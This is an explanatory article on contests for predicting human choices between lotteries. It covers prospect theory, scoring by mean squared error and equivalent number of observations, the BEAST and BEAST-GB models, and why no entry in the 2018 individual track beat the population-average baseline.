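# Predicting individual choices compared with predicting the population average: what choice-prediction contests show

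## What it means to predict a person rather than an average

Psychologists and economists who study decision-making build descriptive models, which describe how people choose rather than how a perfectly rational agent should. Much of this work uses lotteries. A person reads the payoffs and probabilities of two options and picks one, and the model forecasts the pick. Since 2008, some of these researchers have run open contests in which rival models forecast choices that none of the contestants has seen. Most of the models forecast a choice rate, the share of a group that will take an option, which is a different task from forecasting what one particular person will do.

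In one problem from the first of these contests, described in *A Choice Prediction Competition* (Erev, Ert and colleagues, 2010), 20 students at the Technion in Israel chose between 10.6 shekels for sure and a gamble that paid 24.3 shekels with probability 0.04 and 9.7 shekels otherwise. Thirteen of the 20 took the gamble. If a large new group of Technion students faced the same choice, a forecast that roughly 65% of them would gamble should come fairly close. If the forecaster must instead predict one student's choice and knows nothing else about that student, the best forecast is still 65%, but a yes-or-no guess based on it will be wrong about one time in three.

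Whether the forecaster can improve on that depends on why the seven students declined. They may be cautious people who would decline this gamble again tomorrow, and others too. Or they may have been close to indifferent and happened to choose the safe option. Learning about the person improves the forecast only in the first case.

### Three theories of choice under risk

The oldest rule for choosing between lotteries is to pick the one with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. The gamble above has an expected value of 0.04 × 24.3 + 0.96 × 9.7 = 10.28 shekels, less than the sure 10.6, so a person who followed the rule would take the sure money. Most of the students chose the gamble. The rule also can't explain differences between people, since everyone who applies it to the same lotteries gets the same answer.

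Expected utility theory replaces the amount of money with its usefulness to the person, written u. The person still weights each outcome by its probability. Economists usually assume that u is concave, meaning that each further shekel adds less usefulness than the one before. A person with a concave u is risk averse and prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same expected value. Under this theory, two people can choose differently because their utility curves can bend by different amounts.

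In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) proposed an alternative to expected utility theory in which people value gains and losses from a reference point instead of final wealth, and losses weigh more heavily than gains of the same size. People also replace probabilities with decision weights, which are too high for small probabilities and too low for most others. A later version, cumulative prospect theory (CPT), derives the weights from the ranking of the outcomes.

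One of the 1979 problems distinguishes all three. Respondents imagined choosing between a 0.001 chance of winning 6,000 Israeli pounds and a 0.002 chance of winning 3,000, which was about a typical family's monthly net income at the time. Both options have an expected value of 6 pounds, so the expected value rule favours neither. If u is concave, winning 6,000 is worth less than twice as much as winning 3,000, so expected utility favours the 0.002 chance of 3,000. But 73% of the 66 respondents chose the 0.001 chance of 6,000.

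A u that curves the other way over this range could explain that preference, but not also the opposite one that Kahneman and Tversky found in a companion problem. Offered a 0.45 chance of 6,000 or a 0.90 chance of 3,000, 86% preferred the 3,000. The prizes are the same and one chance is again double the other, so any single u has to favour the same prize in both problems.

Prospect theory can produce both majorities. Take the curves that Erev and colleagues later fitted to 60 lotteries of their own, in which the value of a gain x is x^0.7 and the weight of a probability p is

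w(p) = p^0.65 / (p^0.65 + (1 − p)^0.65)^(1/0.65).

The prize of 6,000 is then worth 1.62 times the prize of 3,000. The probabilities 0.001 and 0.002 get weights of 0.0110 and 0.0172, a ratio of 0.64, and 0.64 × 1.62 = 1.04, so the gamble on the larger prize has a slightly higher value. For probabilities of 0.45 and 0.90, the ratio of the weights is 0.55 and the product is 0.89, so the gamble on the smaller prize has the higher value. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* tested the 1979 problems on 4,098 people in 19 countries and found the same pattern in 94% of the items, mostly by smaller margins.

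All three theories describe a single decision-maker, but most of the evidence for them is reported as percentages of a group. In the problem with the tiny probabilities, 27% of respondents went against the majority. Prospect theory can account for them by giving them different curves or by adding a random element to choice, but these two approaches have quite different consequences for predicting an individual.

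### Scoring a forecast

The contests score forecasts by mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. For single choices, the outcome is 1 if the person chose option B and 0 if the person chose A. A forecast of 0.6 has a squared error of 0.4² = 0.16 if the person chose B and 0.6² = 0.36 if the person chose A. Forecasters minimize their expected MSE by reporting the probability they believe. If 60% of people choose B, forecasting 0.6 for everybody gives an MSE of 0.24, while rounding up to 1 gives 0.40.

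A model's output is a forecast only if the model was not fitted to the choices it is predicting. Researchers therefore test models on held-out data, which are choices they set aside during fitting. On Hebrew University's *Choice Prediction Competition* page, the organisers describe this kind of test as the purpose of the contest. Contestants fit their models to one large experiment and then predict the results of another that uses similar but different problems.

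Testing on new games matters even for models with few parameters. In *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations*, Erev, Roth and colleagues (2007) had people play 40 randomly generated two-player games for 500 rounds each. They fitted several models of learning to 30 of the games and tested them on the other 10. On the first 30 games, a model with five adjustable parameters had the lowest error, 0.0211, compared with 0.0223 for a simple reinforcement-learning model with two. On the 10 new games, the five-parameter model had a higher error than the simple one, 0.0284 compared with 0.0274, because its extra parameters had partly fitted chance features of the first 30.

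A forecast about a person also needs a baseline for comparison. The natural one is the average baseline, which assumes that the person will choose as other people did on average in the same problem. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, called it the naive baseline. They computed it from at least 90 other people per problem for the individual track of their 2018 contest, where no entry beat it. The name "naive" slightly understates the baseline's strength, because it uses data on the same problem, which a model facing a new problem does not have.

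### Two groups with the same average

Suppose 60% of the people in each of two groups choose B. In the first group, each person chooses B with probability 0.6. In the second, 60% of the people always choose B and the rest never do.

The average baseline forecasts 0.6 for every person in both groups, giving an MSE of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24 in each. In group one, studying the people cannot lower this error, because there is nothing to learn about them that would help predict their choices. In group two, a forecaster who knows which kind each person is can forecast 1 for the first kind and 0 for the second, which reduces the error to zero.

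No statistical method can distinguish the two groups from one choice per person, because 60% of people choose B in both. A second round of the same choice shows the difference. In group one, 36% of people choose B twice, 16% choose A twice and 48% switch, while in group two nobody switches.

A model called Ensemble, which assumes that each choice follows one of four equally likely rules, won one of the three competitions that Erev and colleagues reported in 2010. The organisers noted that its success could mean that different people use different rules, that the same person uses different rules at different times, or that different problems prompt people to use different rules. Forecasting the average does not require knowing which of these explanations is right.

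### Splitting the error into heterogeneity and noise

Real groups fall somewhere between the two extremes, and a short derivation shows where the error of the average baseline comes from. Let y be a person's choice (1 or 0), p that person's own probability of choosing B in this problem, and p̄ the average of p over the group. Then

y − p̄ = (y − p) + (p − p̄).

Square both sides and average over people and occasions. The cross term drops out, because a person's choices average p and so y − p averages zero for each person, whatever p may be. What remains is

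MSE of the average baseline = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p between people.

Let p be the probability that a person chooses a given option, and p̄ the average of p across people. The total variance in choices is p̄(1 − p̄), which is 0.24 when the average is 0.6. This total is the sum of choice noise and heterogeneity. Choice noise is the average of p(1 − p), and it measures how much one person's answers to the same problem vary between occasions. Heterogeneity is the variance of p, and it measures lasting differences between people. The whole 0.24 is noise in group one, where everyone has a p of 0.6, and heterogeneity in group two, where 60% of people always choose the option and the rest never do.

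Suppose half the people choose B with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.4, so the population average is 0.6. Although one half is twice as likely as the other to choose B, the heterogeneity is only 0.2² = 0.04. The noise is the average of 0.8 × 0.2 and 0.4 × 0.6, which is 0.20. A forecaster who knew every person's tendency exactly would therefore cut the error from 0.24 to 0.20, a reduction of one sixth. The remaining 0.20 sets the noise ceiling, the best accuracy any model could reach given that people do not repeat their own choices perfectly. A fair score should compare a model's gain with the achievable 0.04 instead of the full 0.24, which is roughly the idea behind a measure that economists call completeness.

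Experimenters can estimate the noise by asking each person the same question twice. A person with probability p gives two different answers with probability 2p(1 − p), so the choice noise is half the share of people who switch, or 24% in group one and 20% in the mixed group. This assumes the two answers are independent. People who remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent will look less noisy than they are, and people whose tastes have changed in between will look noisier. What counts as noise also depends on what the forecaster can observe. It includes the effects of mood, fatigue and misread probabilities, and a forecaster who could observe those might predict part of it.

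The size of the noise also depends on the target. In the 2018 contest people made 25 choices in each problem, and Plonsky and colleagues asked for predictions of the choice rate in each block of five. Averaging five independent choices divides the noise by five. In the mixed group the baseline's error would then be 0.04 + 0.20/5 = 0.08. Heterogeneity would make up half of that error instead of a sixth, so knowing the individual could remove a much larger share of it. Successive choices by one person are unlikely to be fully independent, so the noise may fall by less than this.

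### What carries over from one problem to another

Differences between people limit how much a forecaster can gain by predicting individuals rather than the average. The actual gain is usually well below this limit, because reaching it would require knowing each person's tendency in the problem being predicted, and forecasters normally have only the person's choices in other problems.

A person's departure from the group average in a given problem combines a general tendency with a reaction specific to that problem. The general tendency might be to take the riskier option 10 percentage points more often than other people do. The specific reaction might arise because one of the prizes is exactly what the person owes a friend. If these specific reactions are unrelated from one problem to the next, the person's choices in other problems can help estimate the general tendency but not the specific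 reaction. A person can therefore give the same answer every time a problem is repeated and still be hard to predict from answers to different problems.

The line between a person's general tendencies and their reactions to particular problems depends on the forecaster's model. Suppose some people dislike losses more than others do. A forecaster who tracks only each person's overall rate of risk-taking will treat their caution in problems with losses as a set of unrelated reactions, but one who fits a loss-aversion parameter to each person can use that caution to predict their choice in the next problem with a loss. Much of the case for fitting theories such as prospect theory to each person rests on the hope that reactions that seem specific to one problem follow a pattern.

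Even a real general tendency is hard to measure. If 0.01 of the mixed group's heterogeneity of 0.04 carries over between problems, the other 0.03 is specific to single problems. Together with the noise of 0.20, that leaves a variance of 0.23 that a forecaster cannot predict from a person's other choices. The forecaster can estimate the person's general tendency by averaging the gaps between the person's choices and the group's across n other problems with the same mix of variances. This estimate has an error variance of 0.23/n, because each choice includes its own noise and problem-specific reaction.

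How far should the forecast move from the group average towards the personal estimate? If it moves by a fraction w, the expected squared error about the person's tendency is

(1 − w)² × 0.01 + w² × 0.23/n.

The first term is the cost of ignoring real differences, the second the cost of believing in accidental ones. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best fraction:

w = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.23/n) = n / (n + 23).

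Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls the personal estimate towards the group mean. The table shows the resulting MSE for the person's next choice. The average baseline has an MSE of 0.240, and perfect knowledge of the general tendency would reduce it to 0.230.

| Other choices observed | MSE, personal estimate taken at face value | Best fraction w | MSE, personal estimate shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|
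| 10 | 0.253 | 0.30 | 0.237 |
| 23 | 0.240 | 0.50 | 0.235 |
| 100 | 0.232 | 0.81 | 0.232 |

Even though people really do differ, a forecaster who has 10 observations of a person and uses the personal estimate unadjusted predicts less accurately than one who ignores those observations. Shrinking the estimate toward the population average prevents this if the forecaster has a decent estimate of the variances, but it cannot reduce the error below 0.230.

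### How many people is a model worth?

The 23 in that formula means that the group average deserves as much trust as 23 observations of the person. Erev and colleagues used the same reasoning in 2007 to judge models. Enough data will reject any model of behaviour, so rejection reveals little about whether a model is useful. They therefore asked how many people one would have to observe in a new game before their average predicted the next player's choice better than the model did. They called this number the model's equivalent number of observations (ENO), and the contests have reported their results in ENO ever since.

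Let S² be the variance between people in the same problem. The average of m people misses the next person by S² + S²/m in mean squared error, where S² is the next person's own departure from the true mean and S²/m is the sampling error of the average. Let M be the model's MSE against individual people. The two forecasts are equally good when S² + S²/m = M, and solving for m gives

ENO = S² / (M − S²).

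The 2007 appendix derives the same expression in slightly more steps. For the first 100 rounds of the test games, S² was 0.03204 and the reinforcement-learning model had an M of 0.03290, so its ENO was 0.03204/0.00086, or about 37. Because the games were played in pairs, this means 37 pairs. Equilibrium, the standard solution from game theory, had an M of 0.0750 and an ENO of 0.74, which makes it less informative than watching a single pair play. For good models, the ENO is sensitive to small changes in M because its denominator is a small difference between two estimates. An M of 0.0330 instead of 0.0329 would have lowered the ENO from 37 to 33.

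A forecaster can also use ENO to combine a model with data. If their errors are unrelated, the model's prediction should get a weight of ENO/(ENO + m), and the average of m observed people should get the rest. This is the shrinkage formula again, with the model in place of the group mean.

A high ENO does not mean that the model predicts individuals well. As Erev and colleagues pointed out, it rises with the accuracy of the model but also with the variation between people, because the more people vary, the less each observation of one is worth. The lottery experiment from the start of this section makes the point in numbers. There S² was 0.1636 on the held-out problems, and the most accurate model was a version of CPT with a random element in choice. Its forecasts missed the observed choice rates by a mean squared distance of 0.0102. Each of those rates came from only 20 people, so sampling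 error accounts for 0.1636/20 = 0.0082 of the distance, and the model's own error about the average is the remaining 0.0020. That gives the ENO of 81 that Erev and colleagues reported. (Their text converts between the two measures with a factor of 20/19, but their figures only work with 19/20.)

When the same model predicts the choice of a single student instead of the average, its MSE is 0.1636 + 0.0020 = 0.1656. A model that predicted the average perfectly would still have an MSE of 0.1636, because students' choices vary around the average. This variation accounts for almost 99% of the model's error, and predicting the average more accurately can't reduce it.

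## Predicting average choices: the competitions and the large datasets

The CPT model with an ENO of 81 came from one of three open contests that Ido Erev, Eyal Ert and the economist Alvin Roth ran in parallel in 2008 and reported in 2010. Roth had complained that theories of choice rarely make clear when they apply. He suggested that theorists print a toll-free number and be ready to tell users what their theory predicts. The organisers also saw a problem with incentives. Researchers look for the few problems on which a rival theory fails, and readers may suspect that a comparison of models was published because the author's favourite won.

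To fix this, they had an algorithm pick the problems and outsiders supply the models. Each problem was a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with two outcomes. The algorithm drew the probability of the better outcome from one of three equally likely ranges (0.01 to 0.09, 0.1 to 0.9, or 0.91 to 0.99), so most problems contained a rare outcome. It set the sure amount close to the gamble's expected value. A third of the problems involved only gains, a third only losses, and the rest both.

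Erev and colleagues ran an experiment on 60 such problems in March 2008 and posted the results online with several baseline models, including the best they could find. In May they ran a second experiment on 60 new problems with different students from the same university, but did not look at the results until after the 1 September deadline. Contestants submitted programs that used a problem's payoffs and probabilities to predict the share of choices that would go to the gamble. The program with the lowest MSE against the observed shares won, and the winners became co-authors on the paper.

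### The three contests reported in 2010

The contests differed in how people learned about the gambles. In the description condition, 20 students read the payoffs and probabilities and chose once in each problem. In the sampling condition, students saw two unlabelled decks of virtual cards, drew from them as often as they liked, and then made one choice that counted. In the repeated condition, they pressed one of two unmarked buttons 100 times and saw the payoff after each press. Twenty students faced each problem in every condition, and the entries predicted their choice rate. In the repeated condition, this rate was averaged over the 100 presses.

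People chose very differently depending on how they learned about the gambles. After reading about a gamble that paid 24.3 shekels with probability 0.04, 13 of 20 students took it. Only 4 of the 20 who sampled it did so, and it made up 25% of the choices of those who played repeatedly. People who read about a rare outcome tend to choose as if it were more likely than it is, while people who learn from experience tend to do the opposite. Excluding problems in which one option was plainly better, the correlation between choice rates in the first experiment was −0.53 for description and sampling, and 0.83 for sampling and repeated play. In the second experiment, the correlation between description and sampling was negative only in problems with rare outcomes, where it was −0.33.

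Twenty-three entries came in, seven or eight per contest. The table compares each winner with the organisers' best baseline on the second experiment.

| Condition | Model | Correlation with observed rates | MSE | ENO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Winner: logistic regression | 0.94 | 0.0126 | 56 |
| Description | Baseline: CPT with a random element | 0.95 | 0.0102 | 81 |
| Sampling | Winner: Ensemble | 0.80 | 0.0187 | 26 |
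| Sampling | Baseline: small samples of varying size | 0.80 | 0.0244 | 15 |
| Repeated | Winner: memory model built on ACT-R | 0.89 | 0.0075 | 33 |
| Repeated | Baseline: small samples plus the latest outcome | 0.89 | 0.0066 | 47 |

(The published ENO of 56 does not fit the winner's published MSE, which implies about 37. The regression finishes behind the baseline either way.)

Correlation is a poor guide to these differences. Ensemble and its baseline both had a correlation of 0.80, although matching Ensemble's accuracy would require observing 11 more people than matching the baseline's. Forecasts that are all too high or all too close to 50% increase squared error but don't lower the correlation.

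Only Ensemble beat the organisers' baseline. Erev and colleagues' explanation is that the baselines slightly modified models that had already predicted well, while the contestants tried more creative ideas. Ernan Haruvy's regression, which won the description contest, does not model how people think. It takes a weighted sum of the three payoffs, the probability of the better outcome, the gamble's expected value and an indicator of which option has the higher expected value, using fitted weights, and converts the total into a rate. For the 24.3-shekel gamble, which was in the data used for fitting, it gives 71%, compared with an observed rate of 65%.

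Even so, the models predicted far better than intuition did. Thirty-two Harvard students played the description problems and then forecast the choice rates, and were paid more for better forecasts. Their median ENO was 1.9, so a typical student's forecast was about as accurate as one based on watching two people choose. In 97% of the problems, the students' average forecast was closer to 50% than the observed rate was.

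The models also predicted badly outside their own condition. The CPT baseline had an ENO of 2.3 on the sampling data and 2.2 on the repeated data, lower than the 5.4 and 6.8 for a forecast of 50% in every problem. A high ENO on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence that a model will predict well on another, even if the tasks look similar.

### Two contests on games

The organisers then applied the format to games, where a player's payoff depends on what other players do. In the market-entry contest, players repeatedly decided whether to enter a market that paid less as more of them entered. *From Anomalies to Forecasts*, by Erev, Ert and colleagues, describes the winning model as combining high sensitivity to average past payoffs with some initial biases and reliance on small samples of past experience.

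Luke Lindsay used this contest to examine differences between players in *Correlated Individual Differences and Choice Prediction* (2011). Modelling players' traits as correlated with one another did not significantly improve forecasts of average behaviour. A population's average can stay nearly the same when the same traits are combined differently among its members.

The 2011 contests used 240 two-person games, 120 for fitting and 120 for testing. The first player chose "in" or "out". After "in", the second player chose "left" or "right", which determined what both received. The set included versions of well-known games about fairness and trust. Entrants predicted the choice rates of first players in one contest and of second players in the other, and each contest had 14 entries. The organisers' baseline modelled choices as a mixture of up to seven strategies, such as maximising one's own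 payoff, maximising the joint payoff or minimising the difference between the two players' payoffs. It came eighth for first players, with an MSE of 0.00853 against the winner's 0.00735, and eleventh for second players, with 0.00415 against 0.00346.

### How BEAST works

Erev, Ert and Ori Plonsky built the model BEAST as the baseline for their next contest. Prospect theory addressed four departures from expected value. They wanted one model that would reproduce 14, including effects that appear only after people have seen the results of earlier choices. BEAST has no curved value function and no decision weights. A simulated person prefers option A to option B if

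(EV_A − EV_B) + (S_A − S_B) + e > 0.

EV is an option's expected value, S is the average of a few outcomes that the person imagines, and e is random noise. The noise is zero when one option is at least as good as the other in every respect. The person imagines between one and three outcomes for each option and produces each pair with one of four sampling tools:

- The unbiased tool draws from the true probabilities. With only a few draws, it tends to favour the option that pays more most of the time, even if a rare outcome makes the other one better on average.
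- The uniform tool treats all possible outcomes of an option as equally likely, which gives rare ones too much weight.
- The pessimism tool takes the worst outcome of each option. It does so only if the best payoff in the problem is a gain and the two worst payoffs are not too similar. Otherwise it works like the uniform tool.
- The sign tool draws like the unbiased one, but replaces every gain by a single large gain and every loss by an equally large loss, so only the chances of winning and losing matter.

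Before any feedback, the person uses one of the last three tools with probability β/(β + 1), where β is a personal trait, and picks among those three at random. Feedback lowers this probability. For a person with a β of 3 and typical sensitivity to feedback, it can fall from 0.75 to about 0.41 by the end of a problem. Once feedback begins, the unbiased tool draws on outcomes the person has seen, so BEAST can predict choices that give rare outcomes too much weight at first and too little later.

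In one example of how the parts combine, people choose between getting nothing and a gamble that wins or loses 50 shekels with equal probability. Both options have an expected value of zero, so the first term drops out. The unbiased, uniform and sign tools are each as likely to favour the gamble as to favour getting nothing. The pessimism tool compares a loss of 50 with zero, so it always favours getting nothing.

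In the fitted model, β varies evenly between 0 and 2.6 across people, and the average of β/(β + 1) is then 1 − ln(3.6)/2.6 = 0.507. A third of that, 0.169, is the chance that a given draw uses the pessimism tool. A person who imagines only one outcome therefore accepts the gamble with probability (1 − 0.169)/2 = 0.415. The same reasoning over all combinations of tools gives 0.432 for people who imagine two outcomes and 0.394 for those who imagine three. Noise settles the ties but has little other effect here, because its standard deviation is at most 7 shekels and the smallest difference other than a tie is 50/3, or about 17. The three kinds of people are equally common, so BEAST's forecast is the average, 41%.

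In the experiment, participants accepted the gamble in 34% of their choices before feedback. BEAST correctly predicts that participants would be cautious, but its predicted acceptance rate is too high, even though this problem was one of those used to fit it.

The forecast of 41% does not identify who accepts. In the basic version of BEAST, each simulated person keeps the same traits but imagines new outcomes for every choice, and so often changes their mind. Erev and colleagues found that real participants repeated their previous choice 87% of the time before feedback and 83% afterwards, while BEAST predicted less than 65%. BEAST also underestimated how strongly the anomalies correlate within a person. The organisers pointed out that drawing some random elements less often, for instance once per person, would bring the model closer to real individuals without changing any average forecast.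 They left that for later because the contest was about averages.

### The 2015 contest

The organisers published BEAST in January 2015 with data on 90 problems, of which 30 reproduced the 14 anomalies and 60 were random. The problems were more varied than in 2010. One option could have many outcomes, and in some problems participants did not know its probabilities. Each participant made 25 choices per problem, the first five without feedback. Entries had to forecast the average choice rate in each block of five choices for 60 new problems. The organisers tested these problems on 160 students, 80 per problem.

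Twenty-five teams submitted models. Three were variants of prospect theory, 14 resembled BEAST and seven relied on machine learning or similar statistical methods. Variants of BEAST took the first 12 places. Doron Cohen and Oded Cohen won with a version in which people avoid complicated options when the range of payoffs is large and favour them when it is small. Its MSE was 0.0089 and its ENO 13.5, compared with 0.0098 and 12.1 for the original BEAST. When the organisers resampled the test problems, 12 other entries were statistically indistinguishable from the winner.

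BEAST's own forecasts correlated 0.95 with the observed rates. Models built on BEAST took the top places, but this is weaker evidence for BEAST's psychological assumptions, since every contestant could start from a published model that already worked well. The teams that started from something else did not match them.

### The first track of the 2018 contest

The 2018 contest kept the design and enlarged the data. Contestants had 210 problems for training, made up of the 150 from 2015 and 60 new ones, and had to forecast the average choice rate per block in 60 further problems. (The second track, on particular individuals, is the one in which nobody beat the average baseline.)

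This time the organisers offered two baselines. One extended BEAST, and the other, Psychological Forest, combined it with machine learning. Psychological Forest is a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees, each trained on a different random part of the data. Its 31 inputs were the 14 numbers that define a problem and a block, 16 quantities such as the difference in expected value or in the chance of getting the better payoff, and BEAST's forecast.

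Plonsky and colleagues received 20 submissions. The winners, David Bourgin, Joshua Peterson, Daniel Reichman, Thomas Griffiths and Stuart Russell, kept the inputs of Psychological Forest but replaced the forest with gradient boosting, which adds trees one at a time and trains each new one on the remaining errors.

| Model | Rank | MSE | ENO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner: gradient boosting with BEAST's inputs | 1 | 0.00569 | 23.7 |
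| Best entry without machine learning, a variant of BEAST | 2 | 0.00589 | 22.7 |
| Psychological Forest (baseline) | – | 0.00663 | 19.8 |
| Extended BEAST (baseline) | – | 0.00702 | 18.5 |
| The only entry without behavioural theory | 16 | not given | 15.2 |

The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance. The theory-free entry did significantly worse than the winner, but one entry isn't enough to show what machine learning could do with 210 problems. Better evidence comes from a later test, in which Plonsky and colleagues retrained the winning algorithm and Psychological Forest without BEAST's forecast, and then without the quantities derived from its assumptions. Both algorithms became less accurate each time. The winner's forecasts also correlated 0.96 with BEAST's, so boosting mostly made small corrections to a theory that was already accurate.

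In this contest, even a perfect model of the average would predict an individual's choices with an MSE only about 4% lower than the winner's. Each test problem had about 120 participants, and with that number the published MSE and ENO scores imply a variance between people of about 0.1125 in the choice rate per block. Subtracting the sampling error of 0.0009 from the winner's published MSE, as for the 2010 lotteries, leaves 0.0048 as the winner's own error in predicting the average. Its MSE for one participant's block would therefore be 0.1173, compared with 0.1125 for a perfect model of the average.

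### BEAST against prospect theory

Much of BEAST was built to capture learning from feedback, so Plonsky and colleagues also compared it with older theories on choices with known probabilities and no feedback, the setting prospect theory was designed for. The models again predicted the average choice rate, in 48 test problems. BEAST had an MSE of 0.0100 and an ENO of 15.2, compared with 0.0198 and 7.2 for the best older theory, CPT with a random element. Using each model's forecast as an input to a random forest raised the ENO slightly, to 16.8 for BEAST and 7.6 for CPT.

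CPT did much worse than in 2010, when a version of it had an ENO of 81, partly because the problems now included gambles with up to ten outcomes. The version of CPT also differed. The 2010 model divided the difference in value between the options by a measure of how far apart their payoffs were, which made choices more random when the payoffs were spread out. The later version used one fixed sensitivity for every problem. BEAST's parameters also came from a larger training set, which included choices with feedback and unknown probabilities. The comparison shows that BEAST forecast these averages better than this version of CPT, but not that it would beat the best possible version, and on other data it does not.

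### choices13k and the question of bias

The machine-learning paper *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) uses BEAST as "a proxy for current theoretical progress" because it covers many known effects and was designed for prediction. The next step was to test machine learning on far more data.

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues analysed choices13k, a dataset of roughly 13,000 problems answered by people recruited online. Their models forecast the share of participants who would choose each gamble. One model used a neural network to learn the shapes of prospect theory's value and weighting functions from the data. A more flexible network that let an outcome's value depend on the other outcomes and on the competing gamble predicted better. The researchers concluded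 that there was room to improve on existing theories.

Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) questioned what the flexible network had learned. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, they compared models trained on choices13k with models trained on laboratory data and found systematic differences between the datasets. Choice rates in choices13k were closer to 50% than those in the laboratory data, even when one gamble was plainly better than the other. They suspected that the online participants made noisier decisions. When they added a model of this noise to a network trained on laboratory data, the combined model predicted choices13k better than any other model that had not been trained on that dataset.

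Suppose that 30% of participants click at random and the rest always choose the better gamble. The group as a whole then chooses the better gamble 85% of the time. The rate is also 85% if everyone pays attention but mistakenly chooses the worse gamble 15% of the time. A network that forecasts 85% is accurate for similar online participants in both cases, but in the first case its forecast would be too low for a group in which everyone pays attention.

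### BEAST-GB and what its 96% measures

The winning model of 2018 later acquired the name BEAST-GB, for BEAST gradient boosting. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, published that November, report that it forecasts choices more accurately than neural networks trained on extensive data and than dozens of existing behavioural models. The 96% reported for it is a completeness score. It does not mean that the model guesses 96% of choices correctly. Plonsky and colleagues define completeness as

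(MSE of random guessing − MSE of the model) / (MSE of random guessing − irreducible MSE).

All three errors are errors in predicting choice rates. The irreducible MSE is the error that would remain even if a model predicted the population's choice rates perfectly, because each observed rate comes from a limited sample of people. It is estimated as the average squared standard error of the observed rates. A completeness of 96% therefore means that the model eliminates 96% of the difference in MSE between random guessing and perfect prediction of the population's choice rates.

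Differences between people affect this formula only through the sampling error, which almost vanishes with enough participants per problem, however much their choices differ. If 65% of students take a gamble, a model with a completeness of 100% would still forecast 0.65 for every student.

On this scale, BEAST with its original parameters reached 88.9% on the 2018 contest data but only 65.8% on choices13k. A version refitted to choices13k reached 88.3%, about as good as the flexible neural network. Plonsky and colleagues also used the large dataset to test how much theory a learning algorithm needs. With all the training data available, removing BEAST's forecast from BEAST-GB's inputs had almost no effect on its accuracy. Removing the inputs derived from BEAST's psychological assumptions raised the MSE to 0.00877, and removing both raised it to 0.00915. The algorithm could apparently learn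 how to combine the theoretical ideas, but even thousands of problems did not fully make up for leaving those ideas out.

A harder test used 15 earlier experiments with simple gambles and no feedback. The original BEAST reached a completeness of only 36%, compared with 93.8% for a version of CPT. BEAST-GB reached 94.8%, even though its inputs still included BEAST's inaccurate forecasts. It could do so because BEAST ranked the problems fairly well (its forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the observed rates), and a learning algorithm can correct the forecast rates themselves. Those rates were wrong partly because BEAST gives expected value a large weight, while participants in many of these experiments gave it little attention.

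When Plonsky and colleagues trained BEAST-GB on 14 of the experiments and tested it on the fifteenth, with new people and some new problems, completeness fell to 85.3% on average. About 31% of the problems appeared in more than one experiment, so a forecaster could predict the choice rate for these from the rate observed elsewhere. BEAST-GB's MSE was 10% lower than that forecast's. An observed average includes sampling error and reflects the peculiarities of the group it came from, and a model trained on many groups can smooth out some of both. The average is harder to beat when it comes from other people in the same experiment as the person whose choices the model is predicting.

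## The 2018 contest to predict individual decision-makers

*2018 Choice Prediction Competition (CPC18)*, the call for entries by Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, named two tracks, "Aggregate behavior, unfamiliar problems" and "Individual behavior, familiar problems". In the individual track, entrants forecast how one particular person had answered problems that many people had already answered, and their forecasts had to beat the population average. The organisers wanted to learn which kinds of model suit each task.

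In May and June 2017, the organisers ran an experiment with 240 participants, half at the Technion and half at the Hebrew University. Each participant faced 30 problems in random order and made 25 choices in each, with feedback after the first five. Plonsky and colleagues drew 30 of the 240 at random as targets and hid each target's choices in five randomly chosen problems. Entrants had to forecast how often the target had chosen option B in each block of five choices, for a total of 750 forecasts (30 targets × 5 problems × 5 blocks).

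Entrants had access to everything else. The public dataset, *Calibration Data for Choice Prediction Competition 2018 (CPC18)*, contains 510,750 choices. It includes 625 choices by each target, 25 in each of 25 other problems, and the choices of at least 90 other people in every hidden problem. Entrants also knew which people and problems the organisers would score, so they submitted only their forecasts, not their code.

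The average baseline used only the other people's choices. It had a separate average for each block, so it already reflected what people typically learn from feedback in that problem.

### No entry beat the average

Twelve entries arrived before the deadline. The table shows the five best, the average baseline, and a second baseline that the organisers supplied.

| Rank | Forecast | MSE (×100) |
|---|---|---|
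| – | Average baseline | 9.399 |
| 1 | Average baseline computed from a selected part of the data | 9.405 |
| 2 | Switching rule: average baseline for some people, a variant of BEAST for others | 9.415 |
| – | Factorization machine (second baseline) | 9.630 |
| 3 | Logistic regression on the average baseline, the person's past choices and expected values | 9.706 |
| 4 | Average baseline blended with a random forest | 9.803 |
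| 5 | Tree-based regression with many inputs | 9.973 |

The other seven entries did significantly worse than the winner.

The square root of 0.09399 is about 0.31, so the forecast typically missed by 31 percentage points, or about one and a half choices out of five. This is a large error for a forecast based on at least 90 people who faced the same problem in the same laboratories.

The winners, Evan Carter of the US Army Research Laboratory and James Cavanagh of the University of New Mexico, did not use the targets' individual habits. They split the training data in ten different ways. For each split, they computed the average choice rate in every problem and block from one part of the data and measured its error on another part. They kept the averages from the split with the lowest error. Their forecasts were therefore the average baseline computed from fewer people. Leaving out a tenth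 of 90 people should raise the error by about 0.01 on the table's scale, and the actual difference was 0.006.

A later version of the supplement gives the same errors and adds an analysis in which Plonsky and colleagues resampled the contest data 10,000 times. The average baseline beat the winner in 63% of the resamples, the switching rule in 49%, the logistic regression in 21%, the blend with a random forest in 19% and the tree-based regression in 8%. The organisers could not include the factorization machine because they had lost its forecasts by then. The leading entries could therefore easily have ranked differently with other people or problems.

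After the contest, the organisers invited 72 registrants to answer a survey, and 36 did. Nineteen of them had tried to build a model for the individual track. On average, these 19 reported spending 85 hours on the contest and developing 29 models, though their answers varied very widely and some counted work on both tracks. Only five of the 19 said they had found a model that outperformed the baselines, compared with 16 of 24 in the aggregate track. Those five may have believed they had a better model because people who try dozens of models and keep the one with the lowest error on their own test data will sometimes pick one that did well by chance.

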